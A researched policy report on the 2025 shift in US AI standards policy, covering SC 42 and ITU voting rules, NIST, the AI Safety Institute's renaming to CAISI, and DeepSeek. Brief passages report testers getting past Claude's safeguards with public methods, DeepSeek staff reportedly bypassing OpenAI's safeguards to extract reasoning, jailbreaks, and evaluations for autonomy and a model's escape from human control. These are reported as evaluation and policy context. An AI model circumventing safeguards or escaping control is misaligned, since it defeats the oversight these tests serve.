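# The 2025 shift in US AI standards policy: from AI safety to security, competitiveness and countering China

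## How AI standards are made, and what US policy was before 2025

In 2025 the United States government changed its goals for technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). Under President Joe Biden, federal agencies had promoted standards as a way to make AI trustworthy and to keep American companies influential in the international bodies that write them. After President Donald Trump returned to office that January, his administration shifted the emphasis to national security, selling American technology abroad and countering China. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Rivalry with China was already a theme throughout the Biden administration's documents, so identifying what changed in 2025 requires some knowledge of those documents and of the committees that both administrations wanted to influence.

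### Standards and what gives them force

A technical standard is a published document that sets agreed definitions, requirements or test methods for a product or process. For example, standards allow a bank card from one country to work in another country's cash machines (White House, *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology*, 2023). An AI standard might define "robustness", describe how to test a neural network for it, or list what a company has to do to manage the risks of the AI it runs. Most standards are voluntary consensus standards, which interested parties write under open procedures and nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it.

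Other technologies become de facto standards because most people use them, without a vote in any standards body. Adobe's PDF format spread this way for fifteen years before the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it as a formal standard in 2008. A government that wants its companies' technology to prevail can therefore work through the standards committees, or it can help the companies sell so much that the committees hardly matter.

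Companies send engineers to standards meetings because the outcome is worth money. The White House noted that Qualcomm's proposal in the 1990s became the basis for all 3G mobile standards. If a standard includes a firm's patented method, the firm can collect licence fees from others who build to it, and if the firm's existing product already meets the standard, it doesn't have to redesign anything.

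Procurement is one of several ways a voluntary standard gains force. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in procurement and rule-making instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Suppliers are free to ignore a standard, but they may lose the contract if they do. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classes procurement under the government's "power of the purse", which works through incentives, as opposed to its "power of the pen", which works through legal duties.

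European standards bodies are writing technical standards to go with the European Union's AI Act, in a committee of more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognized gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators start by assuming it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may prove compliance in some other way, but few will want to make the case without that presumption.

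The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds both the United States and China, requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A regulation that follows an international standard for an aim such as safety is also presumed, unless shown otherwise, not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. So a country with no AI experts of its own has a legal reason to start from published international standards when it drafts its first rules for medical AI.

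The WTO's members agreed on six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. The US government has long held that any body that follows these principles can produce an international standard, including engineering societies based in the US, and not only a few organizations in Geneva. Two of the Geneva organizations nonetheless matter most for the dispute with China.

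### From proposal to standard in SC 42

ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write general AI standards in a joint committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its parent, JTC 1, is the joint committee for information technology. At a 2017 plenary in Vladivostok, JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as its chair (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42's members are national standards bodies. Participating members (P-members) are obliged to contribute to the work and vote, while observing members mostly just follow it. By December 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members and had published six standards, according to ISO.

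The procedure comes from a rulebook called the Directives. The 2026 edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) replaced several overlapping sets of rules, including JTC 1's own supplement. It was due to enter into force on 5 October 2026, according to *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026). The time limits below are from the new edition. The thresholds for approving a draft are older and also appear in an earlier ISO guide to voting.

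Work starts with a proposal, usually from a national body, and a ballot that lasts 12 weeks by default. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, and a "no" without a written justification does not count. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those in favour must also name experts who will do the work, which screens out proposals that have support but no one to work on them.

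The experts then draft a text in a working group and send it to the whole committee, which has at least eight weeks to comment. The committee next needs consensus, which the ISO/IEC rules define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and even sustained opposition does not necessarily block a text. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. This power is one reason governments track who holds the chairs, although project leaders and editors must set aside their national positions in those roles.

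The draft then goes to all national bodies, including those outside the committee, for a 12-week vote called the enquiry. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

Suppose a committee has 36 P-members. Four abstain and two vote no without giving technical reasons, which leaves 30 votes that count. Twelve national bodies from outside the committee also vote.

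| | P-members | Other national bodies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| No, with technical comments | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Votes that count | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Result | 70% yes (needs 66.7%) | no separate test | 26.2% no (limit 25%) |

The draft passes among the P-members but still fails, because 11 of the 42 votes are negative, just over a quarter. If one of the two outside bodies had abstained, 10 of 41 votes would have been negative, or 24.4%, and the draft would have passed. Each national body has one vote, whatever the size of its economy. Neither the United States nor China can pass or block a text alone, so the outcome depends on how many other countries each can persuade to vote with it.

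If the draft passes without technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it usually holds a final six-week vote with the same thresholds. The ballots and comment periods add up to 38 weeks at their default lengths, and the drafting takes much longer. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once by up to a year.

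ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known standard, took about four years to develop. It sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. The standard came out in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT was released.

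The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit organization, is the sole US member of ISO and represents the United States in SC 42. A committee of American companies, universities and federal agencies decides how ANSI votes. China's member, the Standardization Administration of China, is part of the state. The United States had a strong position in SC 42 on the eve of the 2025 shift. ANSI provides the secretariats of JTC 1 and SC 42, according to its *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology*. In November 2024, Americans chaired SC 42, managed the committee and led its working group on data, while a Chinese delegate led the group on computational approaches. ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

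### The ITU, where governments are the members

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments. Companies can join as "sector members", which lets them submit proposals and comments. The ITU began with telegraph and telephone standards, and its AI work still reflects this, leaning towards network management, smart cities, health and energy use. In November 2025 the ITU (2025) said it had over 470 AI standards published or in development. Its standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary, like ISO's.

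Most ITU standards go through a fast track. When a study group of experts agrees that a draft is mature, the secretariat posts it for a four-week "last call". If nobody sends more than editorial corrections, the draft becomes a standard. If there are objections, the experts revise the text and post it for three more weeks. According to the ITU's *Standards approval*, approval takes two months on average and can take as little as five weeks, compared with about four years for approval and publication together in the mid-1990s.

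A draft that still faces objections goes to a study group meeting, which tries to reach unopposed agreement. If that fails, the draft passes if no more than one member state present opposes it. The rule appears in a working document that the ITU (2023) circulated among its members, and the ITU (2024) did not change the process in the January 2024 edition.

Texts with policy or regulatory implications take a slower route, which the ITU (2024) sets out in a resolution on working methods. The secretariat announces the draft at least three months before a meeting and asks governments whether the study group may consider it for approval. At least 70% of the replies must be in favour for the draft to proceed at that meeting. The government delegations at the meeting must then approve it unopposed, so a single government can block it by objecting. A government can also move a fast-track draft onto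 the slower route by declaring at the study group meeting that the text has policy or regulatory implications. The United States therefore has a blocking power in the ITU that it lacks in SC 42, provided that it attends and is willing to use it.

The State Department leads the US delegation to the ITU. Its *United States Proposals and Positions for the U.S. Delegation* invited public comment before the ITU's four-yearly standards assembly, then planned for November 2020. According to the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, an advisory committee of companies and other interested parties also offers views, which the State Department may accept or reject. The USCIB, a business association, asked the delegation to resist premature standardization of emerging technologies and to keep the ITU within telecommunications and information technology. American companies, in other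 words, often preferred that the ITU not write standards for new technologies, which is relevant to the complaint that Americans too rarely attended standards meetings.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) participates in both venues but does not cast the US vote in either. Founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, it is the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory and not a regulator. NIST develops test methods, sends scientists to standards committees and coordinates the standards work of other federal agencies. It also writes guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing the harms an AI system may cause. The framework lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, transparency and fairness, which involves managing harmful bias.

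### Why Washington worried about China

China treats standards as a tool of state policy and says so in its plans. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan encouraged Chinese companies to take part in or lead the writing of international AI standards, so that taking technical standards abroad ("going out") would help Chinese AI products enter foreign markets. A revised standardization law took effect in January 2018. In October 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council issued a national outline for standardization, with targets for 2025.

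The outline is more mixed than American accounts usually suggest. It called for more Chinese activity in international bodies, but it also aimed to adopt more than 85% of relevant international standards as Chinese standards and to give the market as large a role as the government in supplying standards at home. A country with those goals wants more influence in the existing system and has reasons to keep that system going.

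In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Two months earlier the Commerce Department had put Dahua, which makes surveillance cameras, on its export blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Experts told the newspaper that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. A specification drafted around one company's cameras could therefore become a requirement in another country's government tenders.

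It is debatable how much this proves. Submitting a proposal does not make it a standard, and any ITU sector member, including an American company, may submit one. The human rights objection also differs from the commercial one. A proposal for storing and matching faces might be technically sound but still be bad for governments to adopt, and a procedure that selects on technical merit offers no obvious place to raise that objection.

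In the defence authorization act that became law in January 2021, Congress ordered a study of Chinese influence on international standards for emerging technologies. NIST asked for public comments on the subject that November.

### The 2023 strategy and NIST's 2024 plan

The Biden administration published its standards strategy on 4 May 2023. It covered eight technology areas, including AI, semiconductors and quantum information. The White House wrote that AI promised scientific breakthroughs "but must be developed in a trustworthy and risk-managed manner".

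In the strategy, the White House accused "strategic competitors such as the People's Republic of China" of seeking to undermine the integrity of standards processes. It said Beijing used investment and economic pressure to win support for its proposals and steered work towards the organizations where it had most influence. According to the White House, China also pushed standards through proxy companies in some sectors, regardless of technical merit, to entrench market dominance. The White House named no committee, company or vote to support these claims, and it qualified the charge of economic pressure with the words "is seen as". The strategy is therefore better evidence of what the administration believed than of what China had done.

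The document cites 2019 NIST data on a selection of committees, which showed the United States leading participation in the IEEE, an engineering society based in the US, but lagging far behind in the ITU's standards arm. It also reports that the number of ISO leadership positions held by the US fell 10 percent between 2016 and 2021. The White House saw the election of an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to head the ITU as the start of a reversal.

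The remedies fell under four objectives: investment, participation, workforce, and "integrity and inclusivity". The administration asked Congress for more research money, reasoning that new standards grow out of technical results, and its budget put total federal research and development at $210 billion. It promised to look at shorter visa waits for people attending priority meetings in the United States, and training for start-ups and small companies that had never sat on a committee. It also pointed to an export-control rule that the Commerce Department had revised in 2022 to authorize the release of certain technology and software for standards purposes. After Washington blacklisted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, American firms had feared that sharing technology in a committee where Huawei sat might break the law, and some had held back, which weakened the American presence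 in standards work.

Under the last objective, the administration proposed to work with allies, help experts from poorer countries take part, and hold everyone to open, merit-based procedures. It did not propose to exclude China. The White House wrote that participation should be broad, but "on terms that support the integrity and impartiality of the system".

The 2023 national standards strategy kept the private sector in charge of standards. An official told reporters that the government would not displace companies "or dictate to them", according to Nextgov's *First National Standards Strategy Aims to Keep U.S. Competitive in Emerging Tech* (2023). ANSI (2023) welcomed the strategy for supporting a system led by the private sector. NIST took the lead in carrying it out.

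In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which assigned NIST work on guidelines and testing and told the Commerce Department to prepare a plan for international work on AI standards. NIST published that plan, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, in July 2024, building on the 2023 strategy and its own risk framework.

The plan sorts possible AI standards by how ready the science is. NIST judged some topics both urgent and ready for standards, including shared terminology, methods for testing and measuring AI systems, ways to trace the origin of digital content, risk management and security. Others needed more research before a committee could sensibly write a standard, because a standard that fixes a poor test method can be worse than none. NIST also wanted standards to reflect the needs of people in many countries, and it encouraged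 American experts to work with foreign counterparts early, before countries settled their positions. The plan's tone is technical, and its competitive purpose comes mostly from the strategy behind it.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and placed it inside NIST. Its initial tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks. In February 2024 the department added a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million that year, far less than a single leading AI company spent on computing.

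In May 2024 the institute argued in a strategic vision that beneficial AI depends on safety, and that safety depends on science. It planned to improve methods for testing models, publish voluntary guidance on good practice and help build a wider network of people doing the same work. In July it issued draft guidance, also voluntary, on how developers of powerful models could keep others from misusing them, for instance to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

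The institute worked most closely with the companies through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 29 August 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and to do joint research on capabilities, risks and ways to reduce those risks. In November the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. A joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed in December, but the institute had no power to delay either model's release.

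Although the institute had "safety" in its name, its tests in 2024 largely covered subjects a security agency would have chosen. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary tests of risks to public safety and national security. A month later the institute brought the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency into a joint task force on testing. NIST's older risk framework gave more weight to concerns such as bias and misinformation than the institute's model tests did.

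Its foreign partnerships largely followed American alliances. In November 2024, the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The ten founding members included Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. China was not a founding member, though it had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park a year earlier. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, with no joint result.

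All these arrangements had a weak legal basis. Congress had funded the institute but never established it by statute, the company agreements were voluntary, and a new president could unilaterally revoke the executive order behind much of the work.

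## January to May 2025: the new administration drops the safety framing

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In its opening, he attacked diversity programmes and border policy but made no argument about AI. The administration complained that Biden's AI order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies building and using the technology, as quoted in RFID Journal's *DeepSeek Emergence Comes as Trump Focuses on AI*.

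The reporting requirement, which affected the leading developers most directly, lapsed. Biden had told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to make developers of the most powerful models disclose their training plans and safety test results to the government. His directions to NIST also lapsed, although NIST had already delivered much of what he asked for, including the standards plan of July 2024. Federal agencies that had been studying AI's effects on cybersecurity, education, workplaces and public benefits no longer had an order to do so.

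Most of the AI Safety Institute's work could continue. Congress was still funding it, and the revocation did not affect its voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The joint task force on national security testing kept growing under the new administration and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. But the institute had lost its political backing. The status of guidance that agencies had issued under the old order was also unclear for a few days, as the law firm Mintz (2025) told its clients.

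On 23 January 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote national security, economic competitiveness and human flourishing. It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a phrase that soon affected NIST's research.

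Trump gave three advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan for achieving this policy. They were his science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, the venture capitalist David Sacks. They were also to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed. The White House budget office got 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

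What survived therefore depended on a single sentence about dominance, and an official could read almost any safety guidance as either hindering dominance or supporting it. Trump did not mention standards, NIST or China in the order. The link between the three developed over the following months, in large part because of a Chinese company.

### DeepSeek and the case for American standards

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 rivalled the leading American models, and anyone could download it for free. Reports that it had cost only $6 million to build alarmed investors, and US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value on 27 January, according to Meyer (2025). The cost figure was misleading. It covered only the final training run, not the much larger spending before it, as CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek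 teases out funding, security realities* noted.

Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries". Sacks took R1 as proof that the president had been right to revoke the Biden order, which Sacks said "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", Quartz reported. Mintz's *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025) instead argued that DeepSeek's success called a hands-off federal policy into question, since lawmakers and companies were now asking for tighter controls on chip exports and clearer federal AI standards.

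Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, combined the two positions at his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January. He accused DeepSeek of evading export controls to obtain Nvidia chips, and promised to stop it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025) quotes him as saying, "Stop using our tools to compete with us." In the hearing footage on Dailymotion, he complains that DeepSeek had taken American technology and then says, "I think standards is the right model."

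By this he meant a "light touch", and he gave the example of cybersecurity, where he said the whole world follows the American approach. He was presumably thinking of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies abroad have adopted. He wanted to do the same for AI "so the world heeds our standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Nominee Promises Increased Domestic AI Production*. He also praised NIST as the government's "central hub of knowledge", according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

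This position gave NIST's AI work a commercial purpose unrelated to safety. An administration opposed to regulating American companies could still publish voluntary guidance, and if foreign companies adopted it, American suppliers would already comply. Biden's officials had also wanted that advantage, but their 2023 strategy tied it to fair procedures that would bind everyone, including Americans. Lutnick, by contrast, spoke of standards that the United States would set and other countries would follow.

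### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new priorities to foreign governments on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit, hosted by France and India. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). His subject was "AI opportunity". He told the audience that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

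Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists Vance's four priorities. Vance wanted American AI to be the "gold standard" worldwide, governments to avoid excessive regulation, AI systems to be free of ideological bias, and the technology to develop in a way that benefited workers. By "gold standard" he meant products that everyone would want to buy, which is closer to a de facto standard than to the standards SC 42 writes. He said the United States had every component of the "full AI stack", from chip design to applications, according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, and he invited other countries to work with American firms.

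Vance did not dismiss risk altogether. The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) quotes him as saying, "This doesn't mean … that all concerns about safety go out the window." The dangers he described in most detail came from foreign governments. The American Bazaar reported him saying that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the administration would block such efforts. His security concerns were about who holds the technology, whereas the AI Safety Institute had mostly examined what a model could do in anyone's hands.

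Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025), which cited Reuters. His most likely reasons are in his speech, where he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, which Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described as a rebuke to Europe, and called content moderation "authoritarian censorship". Signing a joint statement on governing AI, even one with no legal force, would have been hard to reconcile with those remarks.

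Supporters saw a deliberate change of course. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised Vance for rejecting European precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation". Britain, which had founded the first national AI safety institute, changed course too. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) noted that Britain announced after the summit that it would remove "safety" from the institute's name.

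### Staff cuts and new terms for NIST's partners

Nobody from the American institute was invited to Paris, according to Axios. A week after the speech, the institute's staff learned that many of them might lose their jobs. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, was dismissing probationary employees (recent hires with little job protection) across the government. The institute was barely a year old, so most of its staff were on probation. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* cited reports that NIST was preparing to lay off 497 people, many in its semiconductor programme.

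It is unclear whether the administration was singling out AI safety. Axios left open whether the institute's staff risked losing their jobs because they worked on safety or because they were the easiest to fire. The institute also had no one to argue its case, because its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure in early February and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left to run ANSI, according to Fortune (2025). One former senior Commerce official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word safety might do no harm in the short term, but that losing sight of what the most powerful models can do would be dangerous later.

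Before Trump returned to office, members of both parties in the previous Congress had backed a bill to remove the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said he would reintroduce the bill. His proposed name was the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

In early March NIST sent members of the institute's consortium new terms in a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which an outside organization works with a federal laboratory. The new terms no longer included "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected members to contribute, according to B&T's *Trump wants America first AI in a bid to remove AI safety*.

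| Subject | Earlier agreement | Agreement of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Encouraged work on finding and fixing discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth | Asks members to "reduce ideological biases" |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | Called for tools to track and identify them | No mention |
| Testing tools | Part of the work on trustworthy AI | One working group is to develop them "to expand America's global AI position" |

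NIST did not announce any of this. The magazine Wired made it public by reporting on the agreement, and quoted an anonymous researcher at the institute who predicted that ordinary users would face AI that was "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe, and deployed irresponsibly". By April, the president's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's own scientists as well as their partners, according to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025).

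The new terms show how the policy change reached technical work. "Ideological bias" is harder to measure than the discrimination it replaced. A tester can compare a hiring model's error rates for men and women, but to score a model's ideology, the tester must first decide what counts as neutral, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

The practical effect is much less certain. The agreement governed what partners would contribute to joint research but did not alter any published standard, and NIST's 2023 risk framework still listed fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The consortium also had little public output that the new terms could have changed. When NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had published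 no records of its meetings or results.

Some of the deleted subjects returned with that relaunch. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* of July 2026, NIST said it expected work to resume "in earnest" that August and listed six task groups. One of them covers bias and other limitations of generative AI, and its research includes misinformation. The group's stated purpose is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.

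### Congress takes up DeepSeek

While NIST was rewriting its agreements, the House Select Committee on China was investigating DeepSeek. The leaders of the committee, a Republican and a Democrat, published its report on 16 April. In the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the members called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security" and made four findings:

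- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company.
- Its model covertly alters answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
- It is "highly likely" that DeepSeek copied leading American models through unlawful distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.
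- The model appears to run on advanced Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands that the United States restricts from export to China.

The House Select Committee on China dropped some of this caution in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), which presented the "highly likely" copying as fact. The release also said that more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated, but that figure applies to answers on politically sensitive subjects, according to Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*.

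The chip finding is weaker than it looks, because some of the "currently restricted" chips could have been legal purchases. The committee relied on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to 60,000 Nvidia chips. Huot-Marchand explained that this total includes the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made to keep selling to China under the export rules. The administration did not tell Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China until 15 April, the day before the report came out. The committee also acknowledged that the extent of the data transfers "remains unconfirmed".

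The evidence of copying came largely from OpenAI, a direct competitor. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek's staff had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and that it had "high confidence" this broke its terms of use. That may well be true, but breaking a company's terms is a lesser charge than theft. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI and other American developers faced lawsuits over their own training data.

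The committee asked for stricter export controls, more money to enforce them and a ban on federal agencies buying or using Chinese models. It also urged the government to prepare for these measures to fail, since China had innovated quickly despite them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had warned in March against treating DeepSeek's success as mere theft and propaganda, because the company had made "genuine technological breakthroughs of its own". If that is right, export controls can slow Chinese developers but cannot keep their models off the world market, and the United States would need another way to persuade buyers to choose American ones. Test results showing that a Chinese model was insecure or censored could do that, and NIST published its first tests of DeepSeek that September.

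### What outsiders wanted from NIST

Outside the government, people who wanted a federal role in AI standards disagreed about its purpose. The companies that reacted to DeepSeek in January wanted to know what the government expected of them. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted disclosure rules. She argued that the United States would keep its advantage through openness, with American rules on how developers share data and on "whether we know how the systems were checked for safety". She also thought the country could not take "the moral high ground" over DeepSeek while its own companies kept quiet about how they use people's data.

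In May, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the House to give NIST all of the additional $47.7 million the agency had requested for AI research, standards and testing (Public Knowledge, *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House*, 2025). Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% in 2024 and carried the cut into 2025. The coalition argued that the money would help keep AI away from people who want to harm "our public safety and our national security", an argument the new administration could accept.

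By then the institute had narrowly avoided the worst of the DOGE cuts. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute would be renamed, though the effect on its mission was still unclear. Axios suggested that the administration's spending on NIST would be a better indication of its priorities.

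## June 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 29 May, Axios reported a new name for the institute, the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, which kept the word "safety". An early draft of the press release also left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department did not explain why it had dropped the name Axios had reported.

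The center stayed inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its tasks in six bullet points. The center was renamed again in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six points almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Two older documents help show which tasks were new. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced the original institute. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 gave the institute detailed instructions with deadlines. For example, it had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) before their release, and it had to report its findings to the president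 at least once a year. Lutnick's statement was a press release that set no deadlines and didn't mention staff or money.

### Standards, agreements and tests

Lutnick's department asked the center to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. The old institute already did this, but its work also covered the authentication of AI-generated content. Biden's memorandum also assigned it guidance on societal risks, such as people using a model to harass or impersonate someone. The institute's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of AI for weapons or cyberattacks would fit the 2025 wording with little change, though a standard for labelling AI-generated pictures would be much harder to fit in.

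The center was also to sign voluntary agreements with AI developers, as the institute had done with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Under those agreements, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The 2025 wording added agreements with "evaluators", outside organizations that test models.

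The department called the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. In March 2025, OpenAI had proposed a similar role for the institute, as a "single, efficient 'front door'" for American AI companies. Biden's memorandum had already made the institute the primary contact for voluntary testing, so OpenAI was asking to broaden that role to cover economic competitiveness as well.

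Testing continued through the change of name. Anthropic reported that the American and British bodies had each examined several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers before deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025) and Opus 4.1 (released that August). The classifiers are a defence against jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) described the company's own continuing work with both bodies. In 2026 the center said it had renegotiated both companies' agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

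The subjects of the tests changed more than the arrangements for doing them.

| Subject of testing | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear risks | Left to the Energy Department | Not mentioned |
| Models acting autonomously | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression | Yes, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
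| Capabilities of adversaries' AI systems | Not assigned to the institute | Yes |
| Backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Not assigned to the institute | Yes |

The department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's officials had named the same three, so only the word "demonstrable" was new. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, suggested what the word was meant to exclude when he spoke to a technology trade association that July. He said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into "a safety model evaluation agency", FedScoop reported. He objected in particular to "x-risk evals", tests for existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten all of humanity. He wanted NIST to return to standards and the science of measurement.

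The old institute's published tests do not fit this description well. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the American tests from autumn 2024. The testers gave the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. On multiple-choice questions about biological research, it mostly scored well below human experts. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, its scores rose and sometimes passed the experts'.

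The closest thing to an existential-risk test measured how well the model could improve other machine-learning models, an ability that worries people who fear AI could speed up its own development. On a scale where 100% is the largest improvement humans had achieved, the model averaged 57% and the next-best model 48%. The test was an ordinary engineering exercise. Kratsios's complaint is also hard to reconcile with Lutnick's list, since four of its six points are instructions for the center to carry out evaluations.

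"Demonstrable" does not draw a clear scientific line between risks either. Evaluators test for hacking and autonomy in the same way, by setting the model a task and recording whether it succeeds. Nobody can demonstrate an AI-assisted epidemic or a model's escape from human control before it happens. In practice, officials had to decide which risks counted. The department introduced its three examples with "such as", so the center could still test for autonomy if its leaders wanted to.

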